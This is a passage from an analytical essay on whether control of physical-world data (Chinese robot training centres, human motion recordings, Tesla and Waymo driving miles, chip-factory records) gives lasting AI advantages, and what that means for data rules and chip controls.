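The Wuhan centre is probably bigger than a typical one. According to The Business Times, the three provinces with the most centres each have more than ten centres and at least 100 robots, which could mean as few as ten robots per centre. Robots also seem to average much less data per day over a year than they can produce on a good day. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum* says that a single robot can generate about four hours of data a day. At that rate, Shijingshan's 100 robots would produce 100,000 hours in 250 days, but the centre's general manager,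 Zhu Kai, puts its annual output at 29,000 hours.

There is another reason for doubt. Zhang cites an industry estimate that China has about 500,000 hours of "compliant" physical-interaction data in total, which centres producing 1.9 million hours a year would collect in about three months. But Hindustan Times estimates that around 13,000 robots went to training centres in the first half of 2026. If each one produced as much as a Shijingshan robot, they would add 3.8 million hours a year, so either output is about to rise sharply or many of those robots are idle.

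Even accurate totals would not be directly comparable. An hour of data from Wuhan records a robot's own commands, which another robot of the same kind can copy, but it may come from a room where the robot has wiped the same table thousands of times. Generalist's later data came from people who wore recording devices while they worked. A robot has to translate their movements to its own body, but the settings may vary more. China's 1.9 million hours also belong to many organisations, so a single developer doesn't necessarily have access to all of them. These organisations use different robots, and Emirates247 notes that developers can't easily use one robot's data on another with different components.

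### Embodied AI as a Chinese route to general intelligence

Some Chinese scientists want this data to help develop AGI as well as better robots. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects their statements in translation. Lu Cewu and Wang He, researchers in Shanghai and Beijing, wrote that large models' lack of physical interaction had become a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua University, based his argument on people, whose intelligent behaviour depends on interacting with their surroundings as well as on thinking. Like the argument from evolution, this explains how human intelligence develops but does not show that a machine has to develop the same way.

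Other statements differ on whether a body is necessary. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, named three routes to AGI: models trained on large amounts of data, embodied models and brain emulation. His view is compatible with reaching AGI without a robot.

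This disagreement is harder to find in official documents, because they seldom address the question directly. An October 2024 grading guide from China's national standards library divides embodied intelligence into stages, the last of which is AGI. A 2025 conference of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence concluded that embodied intelligence is "an important technical path to achieve AGI". But Beijing's city plan for 2025–2027 focuses mainly on industry, with targets of 10,000 robots in use and a cluster of companies worth 100 billion yuan. A planning passage translated by Qian in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* encourages embodied AI and calls for exploring pathways to AGI, but does not describe embodied AI as one of them.

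MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, says policymakers hope embodied AI will bring growth and military power, and it mentions AGI only as a possible added benefit. A government with a growing labour shortage could sensibly pay for robot training centres even if physical experience helped only with physical tasks, so the centres are weak evidence that China's leaders believe AGI needs a body. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of this research will speed up AGI and how much will only produce better robots.

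*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) also describes a much broader project in the city, a "large-scale social simulator" built under Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, to lead AI institutes in China. It combines data from individuals, groups and public services, and models a virtual society of millions of people. Zhu says officials could use it to test policies they can't try on a real city and to monitor how crowds move. According to Global Times, seven Wuhan schools have used the system, including for alerts about bullying.

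Hannas, Chang and Chou say its developers also intend the AI to become more intelligent by interacting with the people it helps to govern. This is a very loose use of "embodied", because the simulator's agents act in software, on the third rung of the ladder, and have no physical bodies in Wuhan. The case that this will lead to AGI rests largely on the developers' stated intentions. The project does show that a government can collect data that a company usually can't. A robotics firm couldn't obtain records from schools and public services across a city just by buying cameras.

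### Companies that need to get into workplaces

In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robotics company Unbounded Dynamics, says that data collection facilities such as mock factories lack the complexity of real factories and shops. However, a factory owner has little reason to let in a robot that drops things. Xi Yue, a co-founder of Robotera, thinks robots must reach about 70 out of 100 in ability before they go into real workplaces, where new data can raise them to 90 or more.

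This makes the early stages difficult, because a robot needs workplace data to become good enough to enter the workplace. Robotera started with parcel logistics, where Xi says its robots took several months to improve. He expects later robots in similar places to need only a few weeks. Logistics is also the most common industrial setting in the training centres, with nearly 40% of the disclosed scenarios. Parcels can withstand fairly rough handling, and warehouse work involves the same movements all day.

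Some companies train robots in workplaces they own. Tesla is reportedly training humanoid robots in its own warehouses, so it doesn't need another business's permission. Others reach an agreement with a customer. According to Arab News, the battery maker CATL said that robots from Spirit AI connect flexible wires at one of its plants and succeed more than 99% of the time. CATL has an interest in what happens to the recordings, because a rival could learn about its manufacturing process from the same video used to train a robot to handle wires.

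China's provinces are also investing in local companies whose systems learn from workers on factory floors, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Embodied AI* (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025).

A developer can also record a place without putting a robot to work in it. Hesai, a Chinese sensor company, sells a camera that makes three-dimensional digital copies of shops and other buildings for training robots. Li (2026) reports in *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems* that the first customers received the camera in July 2026. The copies show where the shelves are, but not how hard a robot has to pull to open a stuck drawer.

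Homes are more private than shops and harder to enter. The start-up 1X wants to place robots in homes, where people will partly control them remotely while the robots learn. The operator may see whatever a robot's cameras capture. The owner can agree to this when buying the robot, but the owner's children and guests have not agreed.

### People who record their own work

Recording people is far cheaper than recording robots. *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, in The Standard, reports that Chinese companies recruit data collectors on social media and pay them about 20 yuan an hour, or 200 yuan a day. The collectors wear sensors while they tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes in real factories, supermarkets and homes. Spirit AI has hired around 1,000 people to record activities, and ACE Robotics puts sensors on workers in shops and hotels to record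 their movements and grip force.

The online retailer JD.com has the largest plan of this kind. It says it will pay 100,000 of its staff and 500,000 other people to track their movements, with the aim of gathering 10 million hours in two years. If all 600,000 took part equally, each would need to record only about 17 hours. At 20 yuan an hour, their wages would total 200 million yuan, which is what the Wuhan centre cost to build. The Wuhan centre, recording 100 hours a day, would need about 270 years to gather 10 million hours.

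JD.com has to pay for equipment and for labeling the recordings, as well as wages. Hindustan Times says that human recordings are far less useful than data from robots. That was probably true of small collections, but Generalist's GEN-1 was trained on a very large one and then needed little robot data for each task. With enough human recordings, their lower price may outweigh their lower quality.

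A number of American firms reportedly pay workers in poor countries, at wages below China's, to wear headsets and touch-sensing gloves on the job. An hourly wage pays the worker once for a recording that a company can sell to many customers. The recording may also help train a machine to do the worker's job. Someone who answers an advertisement can weigh this against the pay, but an employee whose manager hands out headsets is less free to refuse. The European Data Protection Board said in guidelines from 2020 that employees are unlikely to be able to consent freely to monitoring at work, because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

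Consent is also hard to withdraw in practice. A company can delete a worker's video, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it. And a worker who records video in a supermarket also films customers and colleagues, who may not know that anyone is filming.

### Who may use the data and move it abroad

Governments have written more rules for data from vehicles than for data from robots, because cars with cameras arrived on public roads first.

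| Rule | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| China's automobile data provisions (in force since October 2021) | "Important data", including video from outside the car that shows faces or licence plates, and traffic data from military zones | Storage in China, and a government security assessment before export |
| Notice from China's Ministry of Natural Resources (2022) | Coordinates, images and laser scans that connected cars collect of their surroundings | A surveying licence; foreign-invested companies have to hire a licensed firm |
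| EU Data Act (applicable since September 2025) | Data from the use of connected products, such as cars and factory robots | Access for the user, and a contract with the user before the maker uses non-personal data |
| US connected-vehicle rule (2025) | Connectivity and automated-driving systems from companies linked to China or Russia | A ban on selling cars with such software from model year 2027, and such connectivity hardware from model year 2030 |

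The Chinese rules focus on where data goes and who may map the country. The US rule restricts who can supply the system that collects the data. An American carmaker can still train on its customers' driving data as far as other laws allow.

The EU Data Act gives more power to whoever uses the machine. Suppose a bakery in Lyon leases a robot that stacks trays. The bakery can ask for the data the robot generates and have the manufacturer send it to a repair company. The manufacturer needs the bakery's agreement to train on the non-personal data, though it can put that agreement in the lease. The Act also forbids anyone who gets the data this way from using it to develop a competing connected product, so the bakery can't give the data to a rival robot maker for that purpose. The right of access doesn't cover information that the manufacturer derives from the data through complex processing,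 so the bakery would have difficulty claiming a copy of a model trained on its data.

China's car rules don't cover a humanoid robot in a kitchen, though general laws on privacy and data security still apply to it.

### Tesla's cameras in China

Tesla began making cars in Shanghai in 2019. Its driver-assistance system relies on cameras around the car, and the company improves the system by training a neural network on video clips from customers' driving. Each car Tesla sold in China could therefore have sent video of Chinese junctions, signs and scooters to the company's computers in the United States.

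In March 2021, news agencies reported that the Chinese military had banned Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the company would be shut down if its cars spied on anyone. Two months later, Tesla said it had built a data centre in China where it would store all the data from cars it sold on the mainland. The automobile data provisions, which took effect that October, required important data to be stored locally. In April 2024, a Chinese industry association listed Tesla's Shanghai-built cars among the models that met data-security requirements.

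Tesla complied with the storage rules, but its American engineers still did not have the video. Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company send training video abroad, and that the US government would not let it do the training in China. The US restriction was presumably the limits on exporting advanced AI chips. By Musk's account, then, the two governments prevented Tesla from using the computers it had to train on recordings it owned.

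Musk said that Tesla had instead trained its system on public internet videos of Chinese streets and in a simulator. In February 2025, the company released a driver-assistance update for Chinese city streets. Tesla hasn't published a comparison with a system trained on its own Chinese recordings, so outsiders can't tell how much the restrictions reduced the system's performance.

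## Whether control of physical data gives a lasting advantage

Tesla released a driver-assistance system for Chinese cities without being able to train on its own recordings of Chinese streets. Controlling the data about a place therefore doesn't always give anyone power over a developer. It does so only to the extent that five conditions hold:

1. The developer's system needs the data.
2. The owner can keep others from collecting the same data.
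3. Nothing else, such as simulation or public video, will do instead.
4. Data from other places does not transfer.
5. More data keeps improving the system, so rivals with less of it stay behind.

### How well the conditions hold

At least with current methods, robots need physical data to handle objects, while language models have reached research-level mathematics with no sign of needing it. Any system also needs local data for facts that can only be learned by measurement, such as how fast a particular furnace heats up.

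Keeping others from collecting similar data is harder. A developer turned away by one warehouse can go to another, and anyone can film while driving on public roads. In China, the government also supports data sharing and "pushes everyone to work in the same direction", according to Jay Huang of Bernstein Research, quoted by Emirates247. In FreshPlaza's *Chinese robotics data centre uses fruit washing tasks to train AI models*, a staff member at the Beijing centre that released RoboMIND says the centre's approach could cut smaller companies' data collection costs by more than half. Exclusion works best where very few sites do the same work, as with the most advanced chip factories.

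Substitutes are often worse than the real data but still useful. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested one substitute for the robotaxi company Waymo. They trained models only on the movements of other road users, then had them predict the path of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of this data improved the models about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. But Waymo's cars had recorded all of it, so a rival's footage could be less useful. In robotics, Arab News reports that the Chinese company DexForce uses simulation to prepare robots for some industrial tasks in six to eight hours, and claims success rates above 99.9% on certain precision operations.

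General skills transfer fairly well between places and robots if the developer adds a little local data, but facts about a place don't transfer. A car can't learn from driving in Texas where the entrance to a particular car park in Ohio is. Tesla's cars have driven in many towns, but they still choose poor routes and misread speed limits. In Teslarati's *Tesla is building its own maps to fix Navigation issues*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says that the company shouldn't depend on other companies' maps and will build its own with data from its fleet.

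The least certain question is whether more data keeps improving the models. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a power law plus a constant described their models' error much better than a power law alone. The constant may mean that the models were approaching the best possible predictions, but it could also come from the limited data, which covered 5.6 million miles. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a report on Nvidia's driving model, raising the number of video clips from 100,000 to 500,000 cut the error in the predicted path from 1.016 to 0.880 metres, but raising it to 2 million cut the error only to 0.874. The model was small and the researchers kept the length of training fixed, so a larger model that trained for longer might have gained more. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that models trained to imitate drivers approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

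These are averages, and most driving is going straight ahead, so extra data could still matter a great deal for rare dangers without changing the averages much.

### The deployment loop and where it breaks

Many robotics companies hope to build up a lead by putting robots to work. According to Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026), leading Chinese developers are scrambling to build such loops, and it has become normal to advertise the number of hours recorded. With robots that sort parcels, a loop would run like this:

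1. The company installs robots in customers' warehouses.
2. The robots record what they see and do, including the parcels they drop.
3. Staff label the failures, and the company trains its model on them.
4. Every robot gets the improved model.
5. The robots drop fewer parcels, so the company sells more of them and collects more data.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a formula for the growth of such a data stock. The paper is about the queries that people send to AI models, but the formula also fits robots:

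d*D*/d*t* = η*Q* − μ*D*

*D* is the stock of useful data, *Q* is how much customers use the product, η is the share of that use that becomes useful data, and μ is the rate at which old data loses its value. The stock stops growing when useful data is added as fast as old data loses its value, at *D* = η*Q*/μ. Suppose robots work 10 million hours a year, a tenth of those hours yield useful data, and the stock loses a quarter of its value each year as parcels and machines change. The stock then levels off at 1 million / 0.25 = 4 million hours.

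A rival with half as many robots as the leader would level off at 2 million hours of data. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, the leader's error would be only 7% lower than the rival's. The paper finds a threshold between markets where several companies survive and markets where the leader takes the whole market. Robotics could fall on either side, depending partly on whether customers would change supplier for a 7% improvement.

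The loop can break at the second step if customers refuse to let recordings leave the building. A company with five times as many robots as its rival collects no more data if only a fifth of its customers agree to share recordings and all of the rival's do. Customers in sensitive industries have good reason to refuse, and those that agree may want a discount for improving a product that their competitors will buy.

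Rivals can also buy similar data or pool their own. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) worked out when two competing companies that use robots would share data. Sharing makes both companies' robots more productive, but the extra output lowers their selling price. In the simplest version of the model, with the number of robots fixed, sharing is profitable if it raises the industry's total revenue.

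Suppose two companies have 10 robots each, every robot handles 4 units of work if the companies keep their data private and 5 if they share it, and the price is 200 minus total output. Sharing raises total output from 80 to 100 and combined revenue from 80 × 120 = 9,600 to 100 × 100 = 10,000, so both companies gain. If demand is weaker and the price is 150 minus total output, sharing lowers combined revenue from 80 × 70 = 5,600 to 100 × 50 = 5,000, so each company keeps its data to itself.

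In their fuller model, the competitive harm from sharing data depends more on how long robots keep learning than on how fast they learn at first. If robots learn nearly everything from the first few thousand hours, giving a rival more data does a company little harm. If they are still improving after millions of hours, sharing does lasting harm. Tong and Manea conclude that governments shouldn't force every industry to share. The companies in their model are identical, though, so it can't show what happens when a small company faces one with a hundred times its data, the case that worries regulators most.

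### Vehicle fleets with much data and with little

Self-driving cars provide the best test so far, because two companies have pursued very different strategies for years. One of them, Tesla, sells cars whose owners supervise the driving system. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* reports that owners drove 4.25 billion miles with the system in 2025, up from about 6 million in 2021. Musk has said that safe unsupervised driving may take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because rare situations are so varied.

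Waymo runs its own taxis and has driven far fewer miles, but with nobody behind the wheel. In the table, Waymo's mileage and both weekly figures come from Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Tesla's driverless total and Texas registrations come from Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct*, and the size of Waymo's fleet comes from Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

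| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with owners supervising | None, as it sells no cars | 8.4 billion by early 2026 |
| Miles with no supervisor in the car | 271.3 million by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.90 million, average for April to June 2026 | 558,000, best week up to mid-October 2026 |
| Robotaxi fleet | About 4,000 | 803 registered in Texas in October 2026 |

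Tesla had about 30 times as many total miles as Waymo, but Waymo had more than 130 times as many without a supervisor. This is strong evidence against the idea that the company with the most data must lead. It doesn't show that Tesla's data is useless, because the companies differ in other ways, such as their sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers).

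The two kinds of miles also provide different information. When a Tesla owner takes the wheel, the recording doesn't show what the system would have done next. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the claim, calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit".

Early results from Tesla's robotaxis were poor. Boshouwers, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of one collision every 55,000 miles, based on nine collisions in 500,000 miles in 2025, even with safety monitors on board. Electrek put human drivers at about one every 200,000 miles, but that figure includes a rough allowance for unreported accidents, so the comparison is approximate. Tesla's system has also changed since then.

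Waymo's lead in driverless miles may not last. The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* reports that Tesla's Austin fleet of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, grew from fewer than 40 to more than 300 in about a month. Tesla's driverless mileage in Austin rose 30% in one week in October. If its national mileage kept growing that fast, it would reach Waymo's spring average in about seven and a half weeks. One good week is a poor basis for a forecast, but it shows how quickly a company that can mass-produce cars might close such a gap.

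Tesla's billions of miles could also matter more as common mistakes disappear. If a particular dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles, Tesla's cars would have encountered it about 840 times and Waymo's about 27 times. A system can learn more from 840 examples than from 27, provided the company can find them among billions of ordinary miles.

Driving data can also help show that a system is safe. US roads see roughly one death per 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive about three times that distance, or 240 million miles, without a single death. Nearly 2 million driverless miles is less than 1% of that. Understanding Robots points out that a private test track can't supply the evidence, because public roads are far more chaotic. A new company therefore needs permission to drive on public roads before it can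 show that its system is safe enough to be there. This protects established companies even if extra miles no longer improve their models.

A small amount of data can be enough to run a limited service. Zoox has only about 100 purpose-built vehicles, and it carries passengers in Las Vegas between fixed destinations such as hotels and the airport.

### Grasping data and one chip factory's records

Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of data from robots grasping ordinary objects. The data would improve almost any general robot model, because every home and warehouse contains things to pick up. But the company can't charge much more for it than a rival would spend collecting the same data. At 600 yuan an hour, the midpoint of HSBC's estimate, that would be 6 million yuan, or about $830,000.

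Making a chip takes hundreds of steps. In a hypothetical factory with 500 steps, each of which leaves 99.9% of the chips undamaged, about 61% of the chips work (0.999<sup>500</sup>). If better settings raise each step to 99.95%, about 78% work. If the factory makes 360,000 silicon wafers a year, and each wafer would carry $10,000 worth of chips if all of them worked, the improvement is worth about $620 million a year. Finding those settings requires records that rivals cannot collect without access to the factory.

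Those records would do much less for a general model. Suppose the width of a line that machine *i* cuts into the silicon is

*w* = *f*(*p*) + *c*<sub>i</sub>.

Here *f*(*p*) is the effect of the gas pressure *p*, which is the same in every machine, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the offset specific to machine *i*. If *c*<sub>i</sub> typically differs from one machine to the next by 3 nanometres, a model that represents the physics perfectly will still be wrong by about 3 nanometres on a machine it has no data for. If each measurement has a random error of 1 nanometre, averaging 100 of them determines *c*<sub>i</sub> to within about 0.1 nanometres. That is very valuable to the machine's owner but doesn't help the model predict *c* for a machine elsewhere.

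*Structural Dissolution* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that no model trained on generic data, however good its design, can match one refined through years of use in a particular field. The chip example partly supports this, because even a better general model can't guess *c*<sub>i</sub>. But that model may need only 20 measurements where an older one needed 2,000, in which case ten years of records are worth little more than a week of them. The records also lose value whenever the factory replaces a machine.

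Records of failure may give a longer-lasting advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that established companies in complex industries have decades of knowledge about what goes wrong, much of it specific to them and absent from public data. The paper predicts that they will stop licensing access to this data and sell the results instead. A chip factory, for example, would rent a general model, adapt it on its own computers and sell better chips without sharing its records.

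*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) explains why companies with a lot of data may benefit at least as much as those with little when models learn from fewer examples. Companies with more data often have more customers and other assets too, and a small improvement can be worth more near perfection. For example, a robot whose success rate rises from 98% to 99% needs half as much human help, which may let one person look after twice as many robots. A larger improvement, from 60% to 75%, still leaves a robot too unreliable to work alone.

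### Who expects to gain

Some analysts expect the advantage to go to countries with large manufacturing sectors. Tong and Manea note that by 2024 China was installing over half of the world's new industrial robots and had more than 2 million in operation. They contrast China's integrated platforms, which combine data from many sites, with America's competing platforms. However, most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, so China's 2 million robots don't all provide varied training data.

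China's robot factories are also less automated than their reputation suggests. Chen (2026), in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, describes a factory floor full of people winding motors on old-fashioned machines. Unitree's prospectus calls assembly "currently mainly manual", and the company's machinery was worth about $1.7 million in a year when it made almost 32,000 robots. Chen concludes that the robots that build other robots will be Western. But people can record manual work, so a factory full of skilled workers might be a better source of training data than an automated one.

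Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, has studied a possible "industrial explosion", in which robots build the factories that make more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expected people to carry out instructions from AI at first, and robots to replace them later. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a country could lose the race to AGI but win industrial dominance. It also raises the possibility that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

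A head start in factories matters less if a rival's factories multiply faster. Suppose one country starts with ten times the industrial capacity of another and doubles it every two years, while the second country doubles its capacity every year. The second country catches up after about 6.6 years. Better AI could produce that difference in growth rates, so Forethought's question has no general answer. And if the industrial explosion begins with people following instructions from AI, a country with many skilled workers could take part before it has good robot data.

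Others expect whoever has the best models and the most computing power to win. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that hardware isn't holding robots back. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines, so a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. This is a good argument that control is the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that a better language model would remove that bottleneck, because the human operators had decades of physical experience.

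This view has some support in China too. Arab News reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 on its robots were encouraging, and that GPT-7 could bring robotics its "ChatGPT moment", which he defines as robots completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places from spoken instructions. If a Chinese robot maker reaches that level with an American model, the model's owner can withdraw access to it.

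Factory and laboratory owners have bargaining power when there are few of them and many developers. The owner of a leading chip factory has a lot, while the owner of an ordinary warehouse has little because the developer can go elsewhere. A laboratory usually loses its power over a result once it publishes that result, but it can withhold unpublished measurements and failed experiments indefinitely.

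Governments also see physical data as a security risk, as China's ban on Teslas at military sites and America's rule on connected cars show. In 2025, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at the company Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data about its sensors and condition to servers in China every five minutes without telling its operator. They didn't show that anyone had used the data for spying. This risk doesn't depend on the five conditions, because a spy may need only one recording from a sensitive room, far less than the million hours that training a robot may take.

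### What each answer means for AI governance

How much any of this matters for the most capable AI depends on what physical experience is necessary for.

| If physical experience is | Pace of AI progress | Who can reach the frontier | Reach of chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for high capability of every kind | Slows to the speed of data collection | Developers with access to many sites as well as chips | Partial, since data becomes a second scarce input |
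| Helpful but replaceable | Faster for those who have the data | More developers, since data can make up for some missing chips | Weaker against countries rich in data |
| Necessary only for physical tasks | Fast in software, slower in factories and homes | Few in abstract work, probably more in robotics | Strong for abstract work, weaker for small robot controllers |

If AI needed physical data to become highly capable in any domain, governments would have more time to prepare. They could see much of the progress coming, because collecting millions of hours of data requires buildings, robots and thousands of workers. Chip controls would still matter, since a country needs chips to train on the data it collects. But if only current methods needed physical data, a better learning algorithm could end the delay without warning.

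If physical data only reduces the computing power needed for learning, it can offset a shortage of chips. A country with half its rival's computing power would match its rival if its data halved the computing needed to reach the same ability. A country with plenty of chips can likewise run more simulations to make up for missing recordings. In a Reuters report carried by Arab News, Chinese companies said they are trying to save computing power with simulation, synthetic data and more efficient models. It's unclear how much these methods can offset the shortage of Nvidia chips.

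If only physical tasks need physical data, chip controls limit robotics less than they limit research or hacking, for now. Computing needs grow roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, and today's robot models have only a few billion parameters. According to Hindustan Times, reproducing what a human body can do will take hundreds of billions. Going from 4 billion to 400 billion would multiply the computing needed by 100 for the same data, and by more if the data also grew. Zhu Mingxuan, who leads development of a robot AI at JoyIn Technology, expects the chip shortage to become a serious problem as robots grow more capable.

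Chips are also easier to control than recordings. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, and customs officers can inspect a shipment, whereas anyone with access to a dataset can copy it. A government that wants to restrict physical data has to act before or during collection, by deciding who may install sensors at a site.

If only physical tasks need physical data, slow progress in robotics would also be poor evidence that AI is not yet dangerous. An AI could become dangerously good at hacking, or take over much of the research that improves AI, while robots still struggled to open jars. A government that waited for capable robots before regulating AI would then act too late.
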